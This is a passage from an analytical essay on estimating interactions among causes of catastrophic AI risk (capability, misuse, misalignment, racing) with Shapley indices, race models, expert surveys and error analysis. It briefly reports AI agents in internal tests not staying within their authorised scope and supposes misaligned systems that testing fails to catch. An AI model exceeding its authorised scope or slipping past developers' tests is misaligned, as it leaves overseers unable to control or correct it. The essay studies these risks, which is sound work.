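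In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment, too, compares what people who already want to cause harm can do with and without the model. Because the evidence for novices is so different from the evidence for well-resourced groups, forecasters should say whose misuse their term covers, or give a separate term for each group.

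### Racing and misalignment

The race–misalignment term is zero in the running example if capability stays at its reference level. With capable AI present and no misuse, the four scenarios are:

| Scenario | What forecasters must imagine | Risk in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Developers take their time, and their systems have the intended goals | 0 |
| Misalignment only | Systems have the wrong goals, but developers have time to test and stop them | 3 |
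| Racing only | Developers cut corners, but their systems have the intended goals | 0 |
| Both | Systems have the wrong goals, and developers are in too much of a hurry to catch them | 9 |

The second difference is 9 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 6 points. It is positive because careful developers would catch some misaligned systems that hurried developers miss. If no amount of testing could catch them, a race would make no difference and the term would be zero.

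The zero for racing alone is a simplification. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists several dangers of a race that don't require misaligned systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) For example, a country might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Such dangers increase the risk from racing, but they increase the race–misalignment interaction only if misalignment makes them worse.

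### The safety choice in a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how a race could lead to a disaster that none of the competitors want. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

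A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

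s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1, this gives:

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams | 60% | 80% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous, but their additive interaction is 80 − 60 − 50 + 0 = −30 percentage points. On the −ln(1 − risk) scale, the interaction is zero, because 1 − risk is the safety level, and the two factors are multiplied together in the formula for safety. A single "racing" term can therefore combine causes that interact with each other.

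Misalignment is not a separate factor in the model. To calculate a race–misalignment term, we would have to add a world in which AI is harmless however careless its developers are. A race would add no risk in that world. A single team with no rivals would also add none, because it would have no reason to cut safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the risk is therefore 50 percent when a race and misalignment are both present and 0 in the other three cases, so the interaction term accounts for all of the risk.

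That result follows from the assumption that a race does harm only by reducing safety. The model shows how a positive interaction could arise, but it includes no data for estimating the size of that interaction.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's and their own capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

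Adding teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Forecasters who use the number of competitors to measure racing should not assume that more competitors always mean more danger.

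### Luck and falling behind

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Their two competitors are states, and the one with the higher score is only more likely to win. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m = 1 and 99 percent if m = 10. As m grows, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the highest score always wins.

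More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. Public information can raise or lower the danger, since states cut safety drastically when they learn they are close but compete less when they learn they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. The earlier warning about information therefore depends partly on assuming that the leader always wins.

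Experiments could test whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose between Safe and Unsafe development over several rounds. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

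The experiment did not support the main hypothesis. Participants were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent. In unplanned analyses, participants chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The second finding is less certain, because the effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (P = 0.048) and not significant in another (P = 0.113).

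This experiment has the same limitation as the novice trial. Every participant was in a race and only the risk varied, so there was no comparison group without competition. The risk was also of a private setback, not a disaster that would harm everyone. The experiment provides some evidence about how people behave during a race, but not about how much risk a race adds.

Competitors who are behind also behave differently in different models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a lagging state doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms share a single risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If firms can't reliably see whether rivals have stopped, each waits for the others to give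 up first.

Some models assume a level of risk instead of estimating it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing and no risk from a complete pause. Forecasters should not enter these numbers in a scenario table as if someone had measured them.

### The case against racing and the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways a race could make misalignment harder to prevent. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Competition also moves people and AI labour from safety research to making systems more capable.

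They add that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. For example, tests for dangerous capabilities can show that a system is unsafe, but the tests achieve little if competition forces the developer to release it anyway. Racing would therefore reduce both the amount of safety research and the benefit of each result.

Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need powerful systems to study and could also use them to do research. On this view, slowing down AI would also slow alignment research, so racing may add little to the risk from misalignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that capable systems may help with technical research, but they doubt that faster technical progress can solve social problems, such as reaching international agreements or keeping AI out of dangerous hands.

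The supporters' other main argument is that falling behind would be worse than racing. They fear that if AGI lets whoever controls it dominate everyone else, an authoritarian state could use it to entrench its rule over the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. To reflect the risks of a race, they lower each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. A country whose rival races still does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Their case against racing therefore depends largely on whether cooperation or deterrence can influence what the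 rival does.

The two sides also compare the race with different alternatives. Opponents of racing mostly compare it with a world in which everyone slows down, which raises each country's payoff from 1 to 3. Supporters compare it with a world in which only their own country slows down, which lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. A country can't use a race–misalignment term measured against the first world to decide whether to slow down alone. Forecasters should state which competitors slow down in their reference world.

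### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies' decisions in 2026 show both competitive pressure and restraint. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Its new position resembles that of the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, which would stop only if their rivals did.

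In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models after incidents involving its AI agents. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

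These events are evidence that competition affects safety policies and that companies can slow down despite it. They aren't enough to measure an interaction, because nobody knows what the same companies would have done without rivals or how much risk their decisions added or removed. OpenAI's pauses could mean that competitive pressure is weaker than the models assume, or that the incidents were serious enough to outweigh it.

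### More misaligned systems or more harm from each one

A race could increase the risk from misalignment in two ways. It could make misaligned systems more likely, because developers have less time to find and fix problems during training. Epidemiologists call this mediation, since misalignment is a step on the path from racing to harm. A race could also make a misaligned system more harmful, for example because its developer gives it more access or is slower to shut it down. This is effect modification. Grey and Segerie combine the two when they write that race dynamics and other amplifiers make every category of risk "more likely and more severe".

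A race–misalignment term can hide the distinction. In each of the three invented worlds below, a race raises the risk from 2 to 12 percent:

| | Mediation only | Modification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misaligned system without a race | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a misaligned system with a race | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk without a race if the system is aligned | 0% | 0% | 0% |
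| Risk with a race if the system is aligned | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Risk without a race if the system is misaligned | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with a race if the system is misaligned | 20% | 60% | 22% |
| Overall risk without a race | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Overall risk with a race | 12% | 12% | 12% |

In the last world, for example, the overall risk with a race is 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12 percent.

Tyler VanderWeele, in *A Unification of Mediation and Interaction* (2014), showed how to divide the effect of one cause into four parts when some of it may pass through another. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of a misaligned system without and with a race. Let D be the second difference of the four conditional risks, which is 22 − 2 − 10 + 0 = 10 points in the last world. The four parts are:

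| Part of the race's effect | Formula | Mediation only | Modification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mediation nor interaction | what a race adds if the system is aligned | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Interaction only | D × p₀ | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Interaction and mediation | D × (p₁ − p₀) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mediation only | what misalignment adds without a race × (p₁ − p₀) | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Total, in percentage points | | 10 | 10 | 10 |

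The race–misalignment term depends on what forecasters mean by "misalignment is present". If they mean that a misaligned system definitely exists, the term is D, which is 0, 50 and 10 points in the three worlds. In the first world, readers would see no interaction, even though a race multiplies the risk by six, entirely through misalignment.

Forecasters could instead use "present" to mean that systems may turn out to be misaligned, with whatever probability the circumstances produce, and "absent" to mean that every system is certain to be aligned. The term would then be 12 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 10 points in each of the first two worlds and 12 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 8 in the third. It would include mediation, but readers could no longer use it to tell the first two worlds apart.

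A report could avoid both problems by asking forecasters separately for the chance of a misaligned system and the harm it would do, each with and without a race, and publishing all four estimates. Anyone estimating these quantities from historical data would also have to account for hidden common causes of racing, misalignment and harm.

The misuse–capability term is similarly ambiguous, because more capable AI could persuade more people to attempt an attack or make each attempt more dangerous. The novice trial fixed the number of people trying, so it provides evidence only about AI's effect on each person's attempt.

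### The state of published practice

Nobody appears to have published an interaction index for catastrophic AI risk. The SaferAI study calculates Shapley values, but they are for single factors in cyberattacks, and the study uses a log scale that makes every interaction zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, outline a broader framework without numerical estimates. They give each route to catastrophe its own score, then combine the scores with a further function. The misuse score, for example, depends on capability, access, harmful use and the weakness of safeguards. Misalignment and competitive pressure belong to separate scores. They recognise that competition may weaken safeguards, but they call the combining function a placeholder and don't specify how strong that effect is.

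They object to multiplying all the factors, because a single zero would make the whole score zero. That assumption needs a reason for each route. The same caution applies to the running example, where the 6 points of CAR disappear if any of its three causes is absent. Real forecasters might think a race between developers of capable systems could cause a catastrophe even if the systems were aligned.

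Sienicki and Sienicki also write down a formula with an explicit coefficient for each pair of factors. For two factors z₁ and z₂, it is

score = σ(b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₁₂z₁z₂)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) keeps the score between 0 and 1. They have not calibrated any of the coefficients, and they say that the scores are not probabilities. They also warn that a positive pair coefficient, b₁₂, doesn't guarantee a positive interaction in the score itself. Two invented cases, in which each factor is either 0 or 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 2, show how far apart the two can be:

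| | Neither factor | Either factor alone | Both factors | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ = −6, b₁₂ = 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0180 | 0.1192 | +0.0857 |
| b₀ = 0, b₁₂ = 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0.8808 | 0.9890 | −0.2726 |

In the first case, the pair coefficient is zero, but the factors are synergistic because the curve gets steeper as the score rises from a low level. In the second, the coefficient is positive, but the factors are redundant because the score is already close to its maximum. So even with calibrated coefficients, forecasters would have to convert the scores into probabilities of catastrophe and calculate the second differences from those probabilities.

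## Estimating the terms and their error

So far the scenario table has been taken as given. In practice, forecasters would have to estimate its values by asking experts, building a causal model or running simulations, and calculating interaction terms can magnify the errors in those estimates.

### Asking experts

Existing surveys cover very little of a scenario table. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. If current practices continue, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 percent from dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent from competition among developers. (A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion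 in losses.)

The experts rated each risk separately, so their answers contain no second differences. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. These chances add up to at least 180 percent, so they can't be parts of one total probability.

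The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer because it varies one cause, the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly.

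The 8-point difference resembles the effect of capability when misuse, misalignment and racing are at whatever levels the experts expect. The institute could estimate the interaction between capability and racing by asking two more questions, about slow and rapid progress in a world where an agreement had ended the race between developers.

Even then, the answers might not isolate each cause's effect. An expert told to assume rapid progress may infer that developers have been racing, and include some of racing's effect in the estimate for capability. The questions should therefore state what happens to the other causes.

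### Building a causal model

Experts could instead estimate the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, and a model could use them to calculate the risk in each scenario. Suppose a capable misaligned system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe unless testing catches it. Testing misses it 30 percent of the time without a race and 90 percent with one. The risk is then 3 percent without a race (10% × 30%) and 9 percent with one (10% × 90%), as in the running example.

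If misalignment adds nothing without capability, and misuse doesn't change what misalignment adds, these three numbers determine what it adds in all eight scenarios that include it. Estimating three numbers is much easier than estimating eight, but the two conditions are assumptions, and they set several interactions to zero before anyone makes an estimate. The formula in the SaferAI cyberattack models likewise made every interaction zero on the log scale.

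Experts may disagree about a model's structure as well as its probabilities. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one forecaster could use the structure of another's model with different probabilities. If every expert did this with the same few models, readers could see how much of the disagreement about an interaction comes from the structure and how much from the probabilities.

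### Running simulations

Researchers can remove any combination of causes from a simulation and run it again. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) did this for groups of AI agents, each controlled by a language model, in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They studied extreme events in three simulated systems: unstable inflation in an economy, volatility in a financial market and polarisation in a social network.

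In their study, the players in the Shapley calculation were individual actions, such as one agent's trade at one time step. To remove an action, they replaced it with a safe one chosen in advance, which in the market meant holding existing investments instead of trading. They then replayed the remaining original actions and measured how much the risk differed from that of a run in which every action was safe.

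The simulated economy had 10 agents and ran for about 34 steps on average, or roughly 340 actions, which produce far too many combinations to test. Tang and colleagues instead added the actions in 1,000 random orders and averaged the changes in risk. They checked this method on smaller versions with 20 actions, where they could calculate the exact Shapley values. The estimated and exact values had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that the proportions are identical.

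Five language models were tested in each system, and five extreme events were analysed for each. A few agents and a few kinds of behaviour usually accounted for most of the risk. In the economy, much of the risk had often built up long before the event, while in the market and the social network it mostly appeared just before.

One test of the shares was to replace the ten highest-share actions and rerun the simulation. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced the risk by 45 percent in the economy and 60 percent in the market, compared with 8 and 1 percent for ten actions chosen at random. The shares did better than rival methods in most but not all settings. With Qwen-Plus in the economy, replacing the three highest-share actions raised the risk by 32 percent. One possible reason is that a share averages an action's effect over many backgrounds, while the test replaces actions in only one.

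Tang and colleagues calculated only Shapley values. Researchers could use the same method for interactions by sorting the actions into four groups and simulating all 16 combinations of original and safe actions. However, agents whose actions are not replaced with safe ones repeat what they did originally, even if the others behave safely. In a simulation of racing, one developer would keep cutting corners after its rivals had stopped, so the estimates would omit the effect of the rivals' restraint on that developer.

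Simulation also needs many runs. If a catastrophe happens in 10 percent of runs, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.3 points takes 10,000 runs. Every scenario would need its own 10,000 runs. The extra runs would reduce only the random error, not any error in how the simulation represents the world.

### Counting the scenarios

Four causes require 16 estimates, and seven require 128. Forecasters could save work by assuming that no combination larger than a pair has a dividend. This order-2 model has 11 parameters for four causes (one for the reference risk, four for single causes and six for pairs) and 29 for seven.

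In the running example, that assumption would be a serious mistake. Forecasters who estimated only the reference world, the single causes and the pairs would find that capable misaligned systems add 3 points and that racing adds nothing to either capability or misalignment alone. Their model would predict 3 points for CAR instead of 9. It would have no race–misalignment interaction and would predict 8 points instead of 16 for the full scenario.

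Forecasters could find the missing 8 points by estimating the full scenario directly, but they would not learn which triples the points belong to. They could then add the triples they can plausibly explain, in this case CAR and CMR. That makes 13 parameters, so they would answer only three fewer questions than the whole table requires.

Approximation algorithms solve a different problem, which is that some models have too many combinations of inputs to evaluate. A machine learning model with 30 inputs has over a billion. SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, evaluates a random sample of combinations and uses each result to update every interaction term at once. Its estimates are correct on average and get more precise as the sample grows. The shapiq software library implements the method.

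More recent methods fit a simpler model to the sample and calculate the interactions from that model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduces ProxySHAP, which fits decision trees and can then estimate a correction for what the trees miss. ProxySHAP was more accurate than two leading methods in tests on 54 datasets, but its correction quickly becomes less reliable for larger combinations. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a tensor network as the simpler model and reports calculations 25 to 1,000 times faster than an existing method.

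None of this helps much with four causes, because a spreadsheet can calculate every index from 16 numbers. The hard part is getting good estimates of those numbers.

### How errors add up

Suppose each of the 16 risk estimates, including the one for the reference world, has an independent error with standard deviation σ. A pair's dividend is calculated by adding and subtracting four of these estimates. The variances of independent errors add even when the estimates are subtracted, so the dividend has a variance of 4σ² and a standard error of 2σ. A dividend for t causes combines 2ᵗ estimates, so its variance is 2ᵗσ², as *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) proves for interactions in neural networks. For all four causes, the standard error is 4σ.

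The SII is more precise because it averages second differences over backgrounds. Each of the four second differences for a pair has a variance of 4σ², and no two of them use the same scenario. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the variance of the average is

4σ² × (1/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 + 1/9) = 1.11σ²

With four causes and independent errors of standard deviation σ in the risk estimated for each combination of causes, the Shapley interaction index for a pair has a standard error of about 1.05σ. The order-2 Shapley-Taylor index (STI) weights the pair's four interaction terms by 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives a standard error of about 1.15σ. The standard error of a single cause's Shapley share is about 0.58σ.

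If each estimate has an error of 3 percentage points, the results for the running example are:

| Quantity | Value | Standard error | Standard error if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capability | 6.17 | 0.58σ | 1.7 |
| SII of capability and misuse | 5 | 1.05σ | 3.2 |
| STI of capability and misuse, order 2 | 4.67 | 1.15σ | 3.5 |
| Dividend of CM | 4 | 2σ | 6 |
| Dividend of CAR | 6 | 2.83σ | 8.5 |
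| Dividend of all four causes | 0 | 4σ | 12 |

The 95 percent interval for the CM dividend runs from about −8 to 16 points, so forecasters could not tell whether capability and misuse reinforce each other. Even the largest SII pair term, 6 points for capability and misalignment, is less than two standard errors from zero. For the CM dividend to be two standard errors above zero, forecasters would have to reduce σ from 3 points to 1, which would take nine times as many independent experts.

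An error of 3 points is realistic for a survey. Even with a large panel, the study by Saeri and colleagues had a 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities of 16.9 to 26.4 percent, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points.

The SII is more precise, but it is the better estimate of the CM dividend only if capability and misuse interact equally strongly in every background.

The shorter questionnaire also makes the estimated risk of the full scenario less precise. If forecasters estimate only the reference world, single causes and pairs, the order-2 model has to predict that risk from those 11 answers. Its formula adds the six pair estimates, subtracts each single-cause estimate twice and adds the reference estimate three times. The variance is (6 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 9)σ² = 31σ², so the standard error is 5.6σ, or almost 17 points if σ = 3. A direct estimate of the full scenario would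 have a standard error of only 3 points and would not require the assumption about triples.

Errors may not be independent, and in the worst case they all shift the result in the same direction. Heidari and colleagues show that if no estimate is off by more than ε, a share can be off by up to 2ε and an SII pair term by up to 4ε. With errors of up to 3 points, a pair term could be off by up to 12 points. Averaging over backgrounds doesn't lower this limit.

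### Errors that cancel

Much of the error in one expert's answers is probably shared across scenarios. Someone who is too pessimistic about AI will tend to overestimate the risk in every scenario. If the overestimate is always 10 points, it cancels out in every second difference, which adds two estimates and subtracts two. It cancels out in the shares for the same reason. *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (2023) shows more generally that noise with the same average in every combination leaves the expected Shapley values unchanged.

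Interactions are also unaffected by a constant bias about one factor. If an expert overestimates the risk by 5 points in every scenario that includes racing, racing's share will be 5 points too high, but none of its interactions will change.

Standard errors also shrink when scenarios share only part of their error. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) includes correlations between errors in its formula for the variance of a Shapley value. If the errors of every pair of scenarios have a correlation of 0.9, each standard error in the table above is multiplied by √0.1, which reduces it to just under a third of its previous size. The CM dividend would then be 4 with a standard error of 1.9, and forecasters could be fairly confident that it is positive.

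These errors cancel out only if the same expert answers all the questions. Suppose two experts agree that capability and misuse have an interaction of 4 points, but one of them gives estimates 10 points higher in every scenario:

| Scenario | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 11 |
| Misuse only | 2 | 12 |
| Capability only | 1 | 11 |
| Both | 6 | 16 |
| Second difference | 4 | 4 |

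If the first expert answered only the questions about "neither" and "both" and the second expert answered only those about the other two scenarios, the interaction would be 6 − 12 − 11 + 1 = −16 points. With the questions swapped, it would be 16 − 2 − 1 + 11 = 24 points. Neither figure is close to the interaction implied by either expert's own beliefs. Surveys often divide their questions among respondents to save time, but forecasters who want to estimate interactions should ask every expert for a whole table.

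They should also calculate each expert's index before combining the experts. With plain averages of whole tables, the order makes no difference, because the indices are linear. But researchers often report medians, which are not linear. Take three experts who all believe that causes i and j don't interact:

| | v(i) | v(j) | v(ij) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
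| Second expert | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Third expert | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Median of each column | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The median interaction is 0, but calculating it from the median risks would give 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 points, a strong redundancy that no expert believes in.

Calculating each expert's indices first also helps with averages, because the spread of the experts' interaction terms gives the standard error of their average without anyone having to guess σ or the correlation. Errors that an expert repeats in every scenario have already cancelled out of those terms.

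Errors proportional to the risk don't cancel. If an expert's estimates are all double the true values, every interaction is doubled too, but its sign and its share of the total are still right. Shares should also be calculated for each expert before combining results across experts. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each respondent's ratio of AI-related risk to total catastrophic risk, then took the median, which was about 67 percent with rapid progress and 30 percent with slow progress.

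### How consistent experts are

Whole tables help only if experts answer consistently, and surveys about AI suggest they may not. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5 percent. The median was 10 percent for the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, even though that is a special case of the first event.

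Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, assigns versions of the question at random to check how much the wording matters, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, the medians for three versions were again 5 or 10 percent. These medians are fairly stable for a general picture of the risk, but a 5-point change in the estimate for one scenario would move a pair's dividend by 5 points, more than the whole CM dividend.

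Wording can matter far more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other unlikely events as examples. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Still, a survey should use the same wording and answer format for every scenario in the table.

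Individual estimates also differ widely, with researchers' answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent in the survey data that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses for comparison. If an expert gives the same answer, 0 or 100 percent, in every scenario, all the interaction terms computed from those answers are zero because no cause changes the estimate.

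Averaging judges' forecasts doesn't repair contradictions in them. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives an example in which one of three judges assigns a probability of 0.6 to two events both happening but 0 to one of those events. The average of the three judges' forecasts is also contradictory. It is better to find contradictions while the judge can still correct them.

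A scenario table is harder to check, because almost any 16 probabilities are logically possible. An expert can believe that racing reduces risk without violating any law of probability. But an expert's overall estimate must be an average of the risks in the scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Someone who puts the risk between 2 and 10 percent in every scenario can't consistently put the overall risk at 12 percent.

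This check requires probabilities for the scenarios, and surveys don't always ask for them. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal objected to the wording of an earlier question from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario of AI progress as the best match, which is different from the probability that the scenario will happen. The institute revised its report.

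Language models could fill in many tables with little effort, but their answers need the same checks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check forecasts of share prices. The method involves asking a model for the probabilities of single events and of two events together, either in separate questions or in one list, and testing whether the answers are consistent. The test doesn't depend on what happens, so it could also work for catastrophes that have never occurred.

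None of these studies asked people for a complete table of AI risks, so nobody knows how consistent the resulting interactions would be. A small trial could test this by having each expert fill in all 16 scenarios, see the interactions their answers imply, and explain or revise any that look wrong. A few weeks later, the same experts would fill in the table again without seeing their first answers. If a misuse–capability term changed from 4 to −3, there would be little point in publishing it.

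## Whether joint terms give readers a truer picture

An honest risk report must disclose what its authors know and must not leave readers with false beliefs. Disclosure fails if the authors know something important that nobody could work out from the report, and comprehension fails if readers give wrong answers to questions about the authors' estimates.

Nobody knows the true risk from AI, so an answer counts as wrong here only if it contradicts the scenario table. In the running example, someone who thinks that racing is dangerous even without capable AI is wrong in this sense, because v(R) is 0. A report can also pass one test and fail the other. For example, printing the whole table in an appendix discloses everything, but it won't correct any false beliefs if nobody reads it.

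### The same shares in an additive world

Suppose a second group of forecasters believes that the four causes simply add, each by an amount equal to its share in the running example. Both groups would publish the same shares and the same total, but they disagree about almost everything else:

| | Running example | Additive world |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of C, M, A and R | 6.17, 3.67, 3.50, 2.67 | 6.17, 3.67, 3.50, 2.67 |
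| Total risk above the reference world | 16 | 16 |
| Points that arise only in combination | 15 | 0 |
| SII of misalignment and racing | 3 | 0 |
| Risk from misalignment and racing without capable AI | 0 | 6.17 |
| Risk from capable misaligned AI without a race | 3 | 9.67 |

In the additive world, the shares are also the dividends, so readers can rebuild all 16 scenarios from the second group's table. The first group published the same numbers, but its table omits its most important belief, which is that almost all of the risk is joint.

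The first group's averages are correct, but the disclosure test is about omissions. The group could easily repair its omission by publishing any of the indices at order 2. Every interaction term is zero in the additive world, so readers could then tell the two worlds apart. Adding a line with the number of points that are joint would also let them do this.

### What pair terms still hide

An index also compresses the table, though less than the shares do. With four causes, the table has 15 numbers besides the reference world. The shares reduce these to 4, and an order-2 report reduces them to 10. That leaves five numbers free to vary, so very different tables can produce the same order-2 report.

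An easy way to build such a table is to treat the terms of an order-2 report as the dividends of a new world without any triples. The index then gives the same report for the new world as for the running example. The second column of numbers below is built this way from k-SII, which at order 2 contains the same information as the shares and SII pair terms, and the third from the STI.

| Causes present | Running example | World with the same shares and SII pairs | World with the same STI report |
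|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | −1.33 | 0 |
| R | 0 | −1.33 | 0 |
| A, R | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| C, A | 3 | 3.67 | 5 |
| C, A, R | 9 | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| C, M, A, R | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Readers of the SII report can't rule out that racing by itself makes everyone safer, and readers of the STI report can't rule out that misaligned systems and a race are dangerous without capable AI. These gaps are much smaller than the one the shares leave, but only a full list of dividends closes them.

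A pair term can also hide how two factors interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group can get a dangerous model if someone steals it or if its developer publishes it. Either event alone adds 4 points of risk, and both together also add 4, because the group needs only one copy. The interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. Now suppose that theft alone adds 4 points, but a new defence, which adds no risk itself, makes the stolen model useless. The interaction between theft and the defence is 0 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −4. The pair term is the same in both cases, even though theft and publication are substitutes and the defence removes the risk from theft.

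*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives a similar pair of examples from machine learning, with model features in place of causes, and tests how much the ambiguity matters. When Oh tried to identify the type of interaction from a feature's own term and its pair term, the method never distinguished substitution from switching off. Adding the sign of the partner's own term raised overall accuracy from about 50 percent to between 91 and 94 percent. In the invented example, that means printing v(i) and v(j) beside the −4.

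Oh's own proposal is to give each feature one of six labels:

- Inactive: it has no effect worth counting.
- Standalone: its effect is the same alone and with the other features.
- Amplified: the other features strengthen its effect.
- Redundant: the other features already supply most of its effect.
- Gated: the other features weaken it or switch it off without replacing it.
- Reversed: the other features change the direction of its effect.

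In models of insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle hire, 45 to 57 percent of pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley values received different labels. So equal shares often have different meanings in practice, at least for machine learning models.

In a report on AI risk, the labels would add one word for each of the four causes to the list of shares. All four causes are "amplified" in the running example and "standalone" in the additive world. In the world with the same shares and SII pairs, capability, misalignment and racing would be "reversed", since each lowers the risk alone and raises it in the full scenario. All four causes are also "amplified" in the world with the same STI report, so the labels would not distinguish that world from the running example. The labels also depend on a threshold for the smallest effect worth counting, and Oh found that agreement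 with the correct labels fell from 97 percent to between 60 and 70 percent when the threshold was very low.

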